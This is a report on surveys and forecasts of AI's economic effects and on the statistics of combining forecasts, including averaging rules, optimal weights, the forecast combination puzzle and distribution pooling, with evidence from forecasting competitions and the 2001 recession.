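Disagreement about AI's economic effects is about fifty times larger than disagreement about its pace. The pattern holds for labor force participation, household income, unemployment and wealth inequality. For labor force participation in 2050, disagreement about economic effects accounts for 40% of the spread, compared with 0.2% for disagreement about AI's pace.

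Economists' disagreement about the likelihood of rapid AI progress explains little of the spread in their growth forecasts. A quarter of them gave it a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But the typical economist expects rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so this 13-point gap in probability changes the overall forecast by about 0.13 points. When the economists all assume rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts still ranges from 2.9% to 4.5%.

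So the result depends on the respondents' belief that AI progress has little effect on growth. Suppose two people agreed that rapid progress would bring 20% growth and that anything less would leave growth at 2%. The same thirteen-point difference in the probability they give to rapid progress would make their growth forecasts differ by 2.4 points, and a variance decomposition would attribute all of that difference to their disagreement about AI progress.

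The method also handles extreme views poorly. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% when they pooled the distributions, so that a few outliers wouldn't dominate the result, but some AI experts had forecast growth well above the cap. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so it covers both AI just past the threshold and AI far more powerful than that. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may therefore come from respondents imagining different levels of AI capability. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because the written explanations describe broadly similar capabilities. They also dropped between 11% and 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question, because the answers were inconsistent with one another.

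Most of the spread in the pooled growth forecast comes from the economists' own uncertainty rather than disagreement among them. The forecast's standard deviation is 1.49 points, and it would fall only to about 1.37 if they settled all their differences. A treasury that perfectly reconciled its advisers would still face nearly the same range of outcomes. But the proportions vary with the questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which introduces a three-year survey of computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers, uncertainty and disagreement each account for about half of the variation. Many of the survey's questions concern AI itself, such as its share of electricity use.

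### Cunningham's opposite reading

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion a few months earlier. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collected fourteen published estimates of AI's effect, from Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year to 30% annual growth in a model by the research group Epoch AI. "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," Cunningham wrote. He argued that forecasters differ mainly over how fast capabilities will improve, and less over AI's current impact, the speed of adoption, and how well AI's output can replace people's.

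The published forecasts make very different assumptions about AI. Acemoglu assumes AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years, and a Goldman Sachs estimate of 1.5 percentage points leaves out physical work. Korinek and Suh's model produces 18% growth when it assumes AI can do everything people do within twenty years. Most of the low forecasts would rise if they used Korinek and Suh's assumption.

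The two findings are compatible because they describe different groups answering different questions. Cunningham compared models that each make their own assumptions about AI. Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast with those assumptions held fixed, and their sample included few people who expect explosive growth. Academic economists disagree with each other about how the economy absorbs AI. They disagree with the builders of explosive-growth models about both that and AI itself, and nobody has yet surveyed enough of those builders to measure how much each contributes.

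Moll and Imas (2026) provide a useful test of Cunningham's view because they accept the technologists' picture of AI. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, they describe themselves as extremely bullish and think the predicted explosion in capabilities has already begun. They still call growth above 10% in the next ten to fifteen years extremely unlikely, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15%. He and Moll and Imas have much the same picture of AI but disagree about its economic effects. Moll and Imas's baseline is also well above the 3.3% that the surveyed economists expect under rapid progress, so a budget office faces a wide range of forecasts even from economists who agree about AI's power.

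Averaging the estimates in Cunningham's collection has two problems. First, some are projections, not forecasts. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the Epoch AI model, does not personally expect the 30% average US growth over the next ten years that the model produces under reasonable settings. Second, several share inputs. An IMF paper on Europe takes its three main inputs almost unchanged from Acemoglu, including the assumption that 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses the same 23%. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, took its 1.5-point productivity gain partly from Goldman Sachs. The fourteen estimates therefore contain far fewer than fourteen independent judgements, and if the 23% is wrong, several of them are wrong in the same direction.

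### Similar forecasts, different policies

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies. Economists most favoured retraining support, with 71.8% backing a plan to give displaced workers in high-risk industries up to $25,000 a year for two years. They expected it to raise labour force participation by half a percentage point by 2030, or by one point if AI progress is rapid. More generous unemployment insurance was the next most popular labour market policy, with 62.3% support, even though the median forecast was that it would change neither growth nor participation.

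The public liked both of these policies slightly more than the economists did, and was also more likely to support larger ones. Among the public, 47.9% supported a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, compared with 37.4% of economists. A guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more had the support of 57.1% of the public and 13.7% of economists.

Differences in forecasts do not explain that last gap. The public's median expectations for growth and participation are close to the economists', and the economists expected the job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy but opposed it for other reasons. Even if a government got its economists and voters to agree on a growth rate, it would still have to settle their disagreement about the role of the state.

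The answers are less useful for deciding what to do if AI progress is rapid, because the question about support did not specify a scenario. Some economists wrote that AI could overwhelm retraining if it advanced faster than people could learn new work. Others thought rapid progress would make something like a basic income inevitable.

### How AI forecasts have turned out

Nobody can yet score the survey's forecasts for 2030, but many earlier predictions about AI progress itself can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the outcomes of the previous eighteen months. The scoring included Todd's own predictions from March 2025, when Todd argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030.

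According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

| Indicator | Forecast | Outturn |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
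| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

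Todd's FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench forecasts already predicted faster progress than most. The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026.

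Todd's scoring is informal. He chose which forecasts to examine, and many of them measure the same underlying thing, so five misses are weaker evidence than they look. Other forecasters did better on some of the same measures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a group whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The group expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, where the result was 72.6%, and its forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. These forecasters were much closer than Todd's peers, but their large errors were also underestimates.

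As with the OBR's two borrowing forecasts, averaging does not help when every forecast is too low, whatever the weights. Adding more superforecasters to a superforecaster panel would not have improved its forecasts of revenue or mathematics, but adding a few company leaders might have, because their forecasts were too high. Company leaders have a commercial interest in high expectations, though, and nobody would want to rely on them alone.

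Todd attributes the early misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the earlier trend. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two trends, and progress stayed on the faster one.

A public body could add a correction for past pessimism, but it would have to guess how long the pessimism will last. Todd adjusted for it at the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high. If so, raising it to correct for the misses of 2025 would increase the error.

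### From benchmarks to GDP

The people who underestimated AI's progress have so far been right about the economy. Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. The superforecasters who were furthest off on AI therefore look at least as accurate on growth as the company leaders who were closest. This is weak evidence about which group will be right in 2030, since even the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues shows little effect on output before 2027.

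Skill at predicting benchmarks may not transfer to forecasting economic growth. A benchmark score depends only on what AI developers do, while growth depends on whether hospitals, builders and small firms reorganise their work. Carollo and colleagues find that most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all. AI companies' revenue is closer to an economic measure, but $100 billion is small next to an American economy of more than $30 trillion, and some of that revenue comes from abroad. Benchmark results also arrive within months, so forecasters can learn from their errors, but the survey's earliest growth forecasts are for the average of 2025–29 and can't be checked until 2030.

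Pessimism about AI could still have carried over into the growth forecasts in two ways. Economists may have given rapid progress too low a probability, but correcting this would barely change their overall growth forecast. Doubling their 14% to 28% and shrinking the other two scenarios in proportion would raise the forecast from about 2.5% to 2.6%. They may also have underestimated the effect of rapid progress on growth, which could cause a much larger error and can't be checked yet. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on historical data, which the questionnaire displayed prominently. The economists' most common argument, that new technologies take decades to raise productivity, also rests on a few past cases. If AI spreads faster than electricity did, the forecasts that depend on this argument will all be too low, as the AI forecasts were.

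The survey closed in February 2026, before most of the year's advances. The Millennium Prize result came seven months later, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics. The survey's 14% estimate is out of date, and a planner using the survey now should keep its forecasts for each scenario but update the probabilities of the scenarios.

Later surveys suggest that expectations about AI change faster than expectations about the economy. In February 2026, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave the rapid scenario higher odds than Karger's respondents had, but made similar economic forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public again in the spring, and about 80% of each group thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much like that of 2026 (Pethokoukis, 2026, *Transformative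 AI Faces an Untransformed Economy*).

The newest surveys cover shorter periods and point to a risk that AI growth forecasts usually omit. The National Association for Business Economics' *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) found that the 151 members surveyed in September 2026 remained optimistic that AI will raise productivity, but were paying more attention to how companies finance the data centres. At the end of November, the Financial Times and the University of Chicago's Booth School asked macroeconomists about the next recession. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that they expected growth to continue and most often put the start of the next recession in 2029 or later. They thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause. A finance ministry whose scenarios varied only the size of AI's boost to growth would have no plan for such a collapse.

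## The mathematics of combining forecasts

A planner who has one forecast of 0.1 points from AI and another of 0.8 can average them instead of choosing. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the practice back to 1906, when Francis Galton visited a contest to judge the weight of an ox and found that the average of 787 guesses was remarkably close. The arithmetic that explains why averaging works also shows when it fails.

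### Why averaging helps

Suppose two bodies forecast how many percentage points AI will add to annual growth. One expects 0.2, the other expects 0.8, and the outturn is 0.6. Their misses are 0.4 and 0.2, or 0.3 on average. The average of the two forecasts is 0.5, which misses by only 0.1. The same thing happens, to some degree, with any set of forecasts that are not all identical:

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error − spread of the forecasts

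The spread here is the average squared distance between each forecast and the group's average. The proof splits each forecast's error into two parts: its difference from the group's average, and that average's difference from the outcome. The squared error is the sum of the two parts' squares plus twice their product. Across the group, the products add up to zero because the forecasts above the average offset those below it. The average squared error is therefore the spread plus the squared error of the average forecast, and rearranging gives the rule. In the example, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Subtracting the spread of 0.09 leaves 0.01, the square of the average forecast's error of 0.1.

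Since the spread can't be negative, the error of the average forecast is never larger than the forecasters' average error, whether or not they are skilled or independent of one another. But the average forecast doesn't always beat the best forecaster. With forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8, the average beats both only if the outcome is between 0.35 and 0.65.

Now suppose AI adds 3 points. The two bodies miss by 2.8 and 2.2, and the average forecast misses by 2.5, which is the average of the two misses. The spread is still 0.09 because it depends only on the forecasts, but the average squared error is now 6.34, of which averaging removes 1.4%.

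Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call it "bracketing" when two estimates fall on different sides of the truth. The average of the two estimates then has a smaller error than the judges' average error, on any ordinary measure. In their experiments, many people wrongly believed that averaging two judges' estimates gives only average accuracy. An official who has learned the rule can make the opposite mistake and expect averaging to help even when every forecast is on the same side of the truth.

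### The best weights for two forecasts

A plain average gives good and poor forecasters equal weight. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, used past errors to set unequal weights. They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a lower average squared error than either set.

Their method assumes that each forecast is unbiased, so that its misses average out to zero, and that the typical size of its errors stays the same. "Typical error" here means the square root of the average squared error, which counts large misses more heavily than the mean absolute error does. Call the forecasts A and B, their typical errors a and b, and the correlation between their errors r. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means they always rise and fall together. If A gets weight w and B gets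 the rest, then:

average squared error of the combination = w²a² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)rab

This is smallest when:

w = (b² − rab) / (a² + b² − 2rab)

Suppose two forecasts of next year's growth, A and B, have typical errors of 1 and 1.5 points, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The best weight on A is (2.25 − 0.75) / (1 + 2.25 − 1.5) = 1.5 / 1.75, or 86%. This combination has a typical error of 0.98 points, slightly better than A alone. A plain average has a typical error of 1.09 points, so a ministry would do better to use A alone than to average the two.

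The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. It also includes a simpler scheme, which Bates and Granger suggested too, that ignores the correlation and weights each forecast by the inverse of its average squared error. Under this scheme, A always gets 69%.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on A | Typical error, best weights | Typical error, correlation ignored | Typical error, plain average |
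|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| 0.8 | 124% | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.19 |

A weight of 124% on A means a weight of −24% on B. Because their errors are so highly correlated, B tends to miss in the same direction as A but by more, so the best combination starts from A and moves away from B. This is mathematically sound if the correlation is exactly 0.8. But a finance minister would find it hard to explain to a parliament, and if the true correlation is lower, the negative weight does harm.

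### Why plain averages are hard to beat

With the right weights, a combination of forecasts can never do worse than a plain average. In practice, combinations that use weights estimated from past data often do worse. The economists Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, and researchers have since offered several explanations.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to error in estimating the weights. The formula needs the true error sizes and correlation, but a forecaster has only a limited record of past errors. The problem is clearest when two forecasts are equally good. The right weight is then one half, and an estimated weight will be somewhat higher or lower, which makes the combination worse. Smith and Wallis also support the common advice to ignore correlations when estimating weights.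 In the table above, with a correlation of 0.5, following that advice raises the typical error only from 0.98 to 1.01, and the forecaster has one fewer number to estimate.

Estimated weights can also bias the combined forecast, as Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues found in *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016). The usual derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers, but they are estimated from data, often the same data that produced the forecasts, so they vary by chance along with the forecasts. If A's weight tends to be high when A's forecast is unusually high compared with B's, the combined forecast will be too high on average, even though both forecasts are unbiased.

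Random weights also add variance. If two unrelated forecasts each have a typical error of 1, their plain average has an average squared error of 0.5. An estimated weight that is right on average but typically strays from one half by 0.2, independently of the forecasts, adds 0.08 to that, an increase of 16%. Claeskens and colleagues tested the effect with a million simulations of a forecaster who had 30 past observations. When the two forecasts were equally good, estimating the best weight raised the variance of the error by 3–4% compared with a plain average. When one forecast was much better, estimating the weight cut the variance by up to about 15%. The bias was negligible in every case, so the extra variance is the more important part of their explanation.

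Wang and colleagues note that Zischke and co-authors later contradicted this account, finding that estimating the weights adds neither bias nor variability in very large samples. The conflict matters less to public bodies, which seldom have large samples, than to statisticians.

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the gains from perfect weights are small. *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) examines how large those gains are, using real GDP forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American survey. It covers every group of three forecasters who had forecast more than 40 of the same quarters, 6,648 groups in all. In data not used to fit the weights, the plain average beat the fitted weights in about half of the groups.

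Elliott and Liao also found that the forecasters had similar error sizes and positively correlated errors. When they generated random cases with those two features, perfect weights reduced the average squared error by less than 5% in the vast majority. Estimating the weights increases the average squared error by a fraction of roughly (m − 1)/T, where m is the number of forecasts and T the number of past outcomes. With seven forecasts and 100 outcomes, the increase is 6%, which is larger than nearly all of the reductions from perfect weights.

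That formula rules out estimated weights for long-run AI forecasts. A ten-year growth forecast produces one independent outcome a decade, so a single country would need a thousand years to collect 100 outcomes. Pooling many countries would help with forecasts of ordinary growth, but no country has had a decade with transformative AI.

Some of the puzzle may come from the tests that researchers use. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) simulated a case in which the best combination gave one forecast only 25% of the weight. They then used a standard test to check whether the plain average, which gave it 50%, was less accurate. With fewer than 1,000 observations, the test detected the difference less than half the time. Many studies that found no advantage for careful weights may therefore have had too little data to detect one. Frazier and colleagues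 show that the puzzle disappears if a forecaster estimates the models and the weights together, and demonstrate this on daily share returns. A ministry can't do that with CBO's and the OBR's forecasts, because it would have to re-estimate both models itself.

These explanations favour plain averages when forecasts are about equally good, but Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2019), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, warn against relying on plain averages in other cases. In many published comparisons, researchers had already removed poor forecasts, which makes the plain average look more robust than it is. Qian and colleagues also distinguish between trying to match the best single forecast and trying to beat all of them. Trying to beat them all adds error roughly in proportion to the number of forecasts, while trying to match the best adds error only in proportion to the logarithm of that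 number. Searching for ideal weights is not worthwhile if one forecaster has most of the relevant information.

Nobody has screened the published estimates of AI's effect in this way, so a few extreme values can dominate their average. For forecasts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 15 points, the average is 3.3 and the median is 0.4. Wang and colleagues describe the median and trimmed averages, which drop the highest and lowest values, as robust choices when forecasts vary a lot. But using the median amounts to treating the 15 as a mistake. It might be one, or it might be the only forecast that allows for a change nobody has seen before.

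### Forecasts that share their errors

Adding more forecasts helps less when their errors are correlated. Suppose n forecasts all have the same typical error s, and every pair has the same correlation r. The average squared error of their plain average has n terms of s²/n², one for each forecast, and n(n − 1) terms of rs²/n², one for each ordered pair. They add up to:

average squared error of the average = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

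If ten forecasts have equal error variances and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the error variance of their average is 0.8 + 0.2/10 = 0.82 times that of a single forecast. The square root of 0.82 is 0.906, so averaging cuts the typical error by only about 9%.

| Correlation of errors | Cut in typical error, 2 forecasts | 10 forecasts | Unlimited forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 68% | 100% |
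| 0.5 | 13% | 26% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 9% | 11% |

As n grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same, so adding forecasts cannot remove the shared error. At a correlation of 0.8, ten forecasts are worth about as much as 1.2 uncorrelated ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the same general conclusion that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly when sources are positively dependent.

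Economic forecasters' errors are usually highly correlated. Elliott's *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (2011) compared 1,229 pairs of forecasters in the American survey and found only one pair with negatively correlated errors. Few correlations were below 0.4, and the most common values were close to 1. Part of the correlation comes from unforeseeable shocks, such as a sudden recession, which make everyone wrong together. But when Elliott and Liao later tried to remove that common shock, the errors of every pair were still positively correlated.

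AI forecasts probably share even more of their error, because several of them reuse Acemoglu's estimate that 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating. In these models the gain is proportional to that share. If the true share is 46%, each of these forecasts is half what it should be, and averaging them does not reduce the error.

Copies also change the average. Acemoglu's estimate is 0.07 points a year and Aghion and Bunel's is 0.68, which average 0.375. If two more institutions reuse Acemoglu's inputs and get 0.07 again, the average of the four falls to 0.22, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. Elliott and Liao's work suggests dropping the near-duplicates and averaging the rest, which is the best combination in the cases where plain averaging performs worst. Nobody can measure the correlation between AI forecasts until there are outcomes to compare them with, but an official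 can read the footnotes, group the forecasts by the studies they rely on, and average within each group before averaging across groups.

### Pooling whole distributions

A single number hides how sure a forecaster is. Pooling combines whole probability distributions instead. The simplest version is the linear pool, which takes a weighted average of the probabilities that the forecasters give to each outcome. It works as if a planner picked one forecaster at random, with chances equal to the weights, and then drew an outcome from that forecaster's distribution. Its average and variance are:

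average of the pool = weighted average of the forecasters' averages

variance of the pool = weighted average of their variances + weighted average squared distance of their averages from the pool's average

Suppose a cautious body expects AI to add 0.3 points a year, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a bullish body expects 5 points, with a standard deviation of 2. Both forecasts are bell curves. A ministry trusts the cautious body more and gives it 70% of the weight.

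The pool's average is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.7, which falls in the gap between the two humps of its distribution, a tall, narrow one around 0.3 and a low, wide one around 5. Under the cautious body's forecast, 1.7 is seven standard deviations above the mean, which is practically impossible. Under the bullish body's forecast, the chance of 1.7 or less is about 5%. Under the pool, the chance of a value within half a point of 1.7 is less than 2%, compared with about 70% for a value within half a point of 0.3.

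With 1.7% annual growth from everything other than AI, an economy of size 100 reaches 122 after ten years if the cautious body is right and 191 if the bullish one is. The average forecast gives 140, which is about 15% too high in the first case and 27% too low in the second. The average is still the best single number for minimising expected squared error, but that is not the purpose of a budget.

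The pool's standard deviation is 2.4, and the gap between the two bodies accounts for 79% of its variance. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, disagreement among economists accounted for only about a sixth of the variance in their pooled growth forecast. Pooling worked reasonably well there because the economists' distributions largely overlapped. Wang and colleagues note that seeking out diverse forecasts, though good advice for single numbers, widens the distribution of a linear pool. Even if each forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that outcomes they call 20% likely happen 20% of the time, the pool can be too wide. If the forecasters are overconfident, the extra width may correct for that.

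The logarithmic pool raises each forecaster's probability for an outcome to the power of that forecaster's weight, multiplies the results instead of adding them, and rescales the products to add up to 1. If any forecaster gives an outcome zero probability, the pool does too. When the forecasts are bell curves, each forecaster's influence on the pool's average is proportional to their weight divided by their variance. The cautious body's influence is 0.7/0.04 = 17.5 and the bullish body's is 0.3/4 = 0.075, so the pool's average is 0.32. Reversing the weights, so that the bullish body has 70%, raises the average only to 0.41.

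A third method, quantile averaging, averages the forecasters' values at each percentile, such as the two medians or the two 90th percentiles. Wang and colleagues report studies that found it generally preferable to linear pooling, partly because it gives sharper forecasts. Combining two bell curves this way always gives a single bell curve.

| Method, with weights of 70% and 30% | Average | Standard deviation | Chance of 1.2 to 2.2 points | Chance of more than 3 points |
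|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2% | 25% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.3 | 0.2 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Quantile averaging | 1.7 | 0.7 | 50% | 4% |

All three rows use the same inputs and weights. Quantile averaging puts half of the probability in a range that both bodies consider unlikely. The logarithmic pool nearly eliminates the bullish view because the cautious body is so confident, which is reasonable only if that confidence is justified. The linear pool keeps both views and is the safest of the three for this kind of disagreement, as long as readers see its two peaks and not just its average.

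All three methods treat the bodies as separate sources. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) models dependence between sources and finds that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to it. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies experts who share information and also finds surprising effects on the combined view. If two cautious bodies rely on the same paper, an official who multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent will become far too sure of a low figure.

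### What combining assumes

The arithmetic of averages holds for any list of numbers, but the average is useful only if the numbers are forecasts of the same quantity. The official AI estimates only partly meet this condition because some forecast total factor productivity (TFP) and others forecast output. Careful work can correct some of the mismatch, but converting one measure into the other requires a model of how firms invest.

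The forecasts also have to assume the same conditions. CBO and the US administration probably assume different policies, and some of the published AI figures are projections, not forecasts. "Growth will be 2% if AI progress is slow" and "growth will be 15% if AI can do everything" don't contradict each other, and their average describes neither condition. An official can sometimes fix this by asking each forecaster what conditions they assumed and comparing only the forecasts whose conditions match.

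Estimated weights also require past outcomes to learn from, and none exist for transformative AI. Bates and Granger's weights rely on errors that keep the same size and correlation and that average out to zero. Weights learned in ordinary decades would favor the forecasters who are best at predicting ordinary decades, and the next decade may not be ordinary. Qian and colleagues found that plain averages can beat complicated methods when the process that generates the data changes abruptly, because old records then mislead. This is an argument against estimated weights, but it doesn't make a plain average of AI forecasts accurate.

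Bayesian model averaging treats each weight as the probability that a model is true and updates it as data arrive. Wang and colleagues point out that this assumes one of the listed models is true. With enough data, nearly all of the weight goes to a single model, even if they are all wrong. Data that can distinguish the models will also be slow to arrive, because the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues barely differ before 2027. A ministry that starts with weights of 70% and 30% would have much the same weights a year later.

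The assumptions hold much better for forecasts of growth next year or the year after. Several bodies forecast the same measure of GDP under similar policies, and there are decades of actual results to compare with their forecasts. A public body can reasonably average those forecasts while refusing to average the ten-year ones.

### Combining the assumptions instead

When forecasts are too far apart to average, an official can split each one into its assumptions and combine those instead. This is easy with Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's, because both use the same four-input formula.

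| Method | TFP gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two results | 3.7% | 0.37 |
| Average each input, then multiply | 2.7% | 0.27 |
| Take the geometric mean of each input, then multiply | 2.1% | 0.21 |

Averaging the inputs gives 40% for exposure, 36.5% for the share worth automating, 33.5% for the saving and 55.25% for the labour share. Multiplying these gives 2.7%. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. It suits inputs that differ by a ratio, and it gives the same answer whether an official applies it to the inputs or to the results.

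Averaging the two results gives the highest figure because it assumes that either Acemoglu is right about every input or Aghion and Bunel are. But Acemoglu could be right about how many tasks are worth automating while Aghion and Bunel are right about how many tasks AI can affect. Taking each input from either paper gives sixteen combinations, and their average is exactly the 2.7% in the table. Only four of the sixteen exceed 4%.

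The inputs are also easier to check than the result, since surveys can measure them long before the ten years are over. A planner might ask AI researchers what the systems will be able to do and labour economists how fast firms will use them. Listing the inputs also makes shared assumptions visible, because a 23% used by five institutions appears once in the list instead of five times in the average.

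The main risk is that the inputs are correlated. If AI turns out to be able to do more tasks, it will probably also save more on each of them, and more firms will find it worth buying. High and low inputs are then less likely to occur together, so the true average moves back from 2.7% towards 3.7%. Choosing the inputs independently would also understate the chance of extreme outcomes, which matter most to a treasury.

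Combining inputs also requires a common structure. The formula can't represent many of the assumptions of Korinek and colleagues, such as wages that adjust slowly, and forcing every forecast into it could give them all the same error. A looser split reduces this problem by asking each forecaster how likely a given level of AI progress is and how fast the economy would grow if it happened. The survey by Karger and colleagues asked both questions, so a planner can update one answer and keep the other, which isn't possible with only a published total. A ministry that commissions forecasts can require the same breakdown in the contract.

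## How combined forecasts have performed

How much averaging improves accuracy in practice depends on how often forecasts miss in opposite directions. Researchers measure the improvement out of sample. They build the forecasts and any weights using only data from before the forecast period, then compare the result with what actually happened.

### Forecasting competitions

The largest such tests are the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in the early 1980s. The organisers publish the history of many time series, hold back the most recent data, and score entrants' forecasts of it. The first competition covered 1,001 series, and Wang and colleagues report that a plain average of the forecasts outperformed the individual methods.

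The fourth, M4, ran from January to May 2018 and used 100,000 series, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. The winner was a hybrid of a neural network and exponential smoothing, a standard technique that gives recent values more weight. Its error was close to 10% smaller than that of the organisers' benchmark combination. The runner-up used a machine-learning algorithm to set the weights in an average of seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method. Wang and colleagues note that a plain average came third on the yearly series and that the median of four simple methods came sixth overall.

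The runner-up succeeded with estimated weights, but its designers could use 100,000 series to learn which methods suit which kind of data, and no budget office has a comparable record.

In the fifth contest, 5,507 teams forecast daily unit sales at the American retailer Walmart for the next 28 days (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). The 42,840 series ranged from sales of one product in one store to total sales of 3,049 products across ten stores.

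The top three entries each averaged the forecasts of multiple models with equal weights. The winner, an undergraduate in South Korea with little forecasting experience, built 220 models and averaged six of them for each series. Some of the models used their own earlier predictions as inputs. These were more accurate on average in trial runs but less stable, so the student averaged them with models that didn't. The runner-up averaged five models for each series, and the third-placed team averaged 43 neural networks.

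The winner's error was 22.4% smaller than that of the best standard method, but averaging was only one difference between them. The winning models also learned from all the products at once and used information on prices, promotions and holidays, while the standard method extrapolated each product's own sales. The organisers' benchmarks offer a cleaner comparison. A combination of exponential smoothing and ARIMA, another common statistical method, did better than either alone. One person built all six models in the winning average, using the same dataset and algorithm, so they only loosely resemble rival forecasts from CBO and the US administration.

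The fifty best teams cut the benchmark's error by an average of 40% for total sales but by only about 3% for individual products, where random variation hides most of the trend and seasonal pattern. A regional office that needs job forecasts for single occupations may face a similar difficulty.

### Growth and recessions

Growth forecasts are a closer comparison with official work. *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (Stock and Watson, 2004) used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors for each country. Each forecast used one predictor along with past growth. A predictor that worked in one country or period often failed in another, and on average these forecasts did worse than a benchmark that used past growth alone.

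Combinations of the same forecasts often beat the benchmark. The most successful ones, including the plain average, responded least to each forecast's recent accuracy. Stock and Watson found this result hard to explain with a theory that assumes stable economic relationships, and it gave the combination puzzle its name. Qian and colleagues point out that this test is one of those in which researchers screened the models before averaging them.

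The European Central Bank regularly surveys professional forecasters about the euro area. In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tested whether other ways of combining the answers beat a plain average, including trimmed averages, weights based on past accuracy, and estimates of the best weights. Few did for GDP growth or unemployment, but more did for inflation.

Trying many schemes also makes it likely that one will win by luck. If twenty worthless schemes each have an independent 5% chance of looking better than the average, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Genre and colleagues applied a test that corrects for this and warned against assuming that the gains would last. Qian and colleagues report that the improvement became unclear once the sample included the financial crisis.

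A recession shows how a combined forecast performs when the whole panel is wrong. *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform During the 2001 Recession?* (Stock and Watson, 2003) includes among its evidence the American Survey of Professional Forecasters, which had 36 participants at the start of 2000. The table gives the panel's forecasts of annualized growth one quarter ahead.

| Quarter | Median growth forecast | Outturn | Average chance given to a fall in GDP |
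|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, fourth | 3.2% | 1.1% | 7% |
| 2001, first | 3.3% | −0.6% | 11% |
| 2001, second | 2.2% | −1.6% | 32% |
| 2001, third | 2.0% | −0.3% | 29% |
| 2001, fourth | 2.8% | 2.7% | 26% |
| 2002, first | 0.1% | 5.0% | 49% |

The median was too high in each of the first four quarters, so its mean absolute error equalled its bias, at 3.0 points. After the attacks of 11 September, the panel became pessimistic just as the economy began to recover. In the fourth quarter of 2001, forecasters gave an 82% chance that GDP was falling that quarter, but it grew by 2.7%. The median combined some three dozen forecasts and still missed both the downturn and the recovery.

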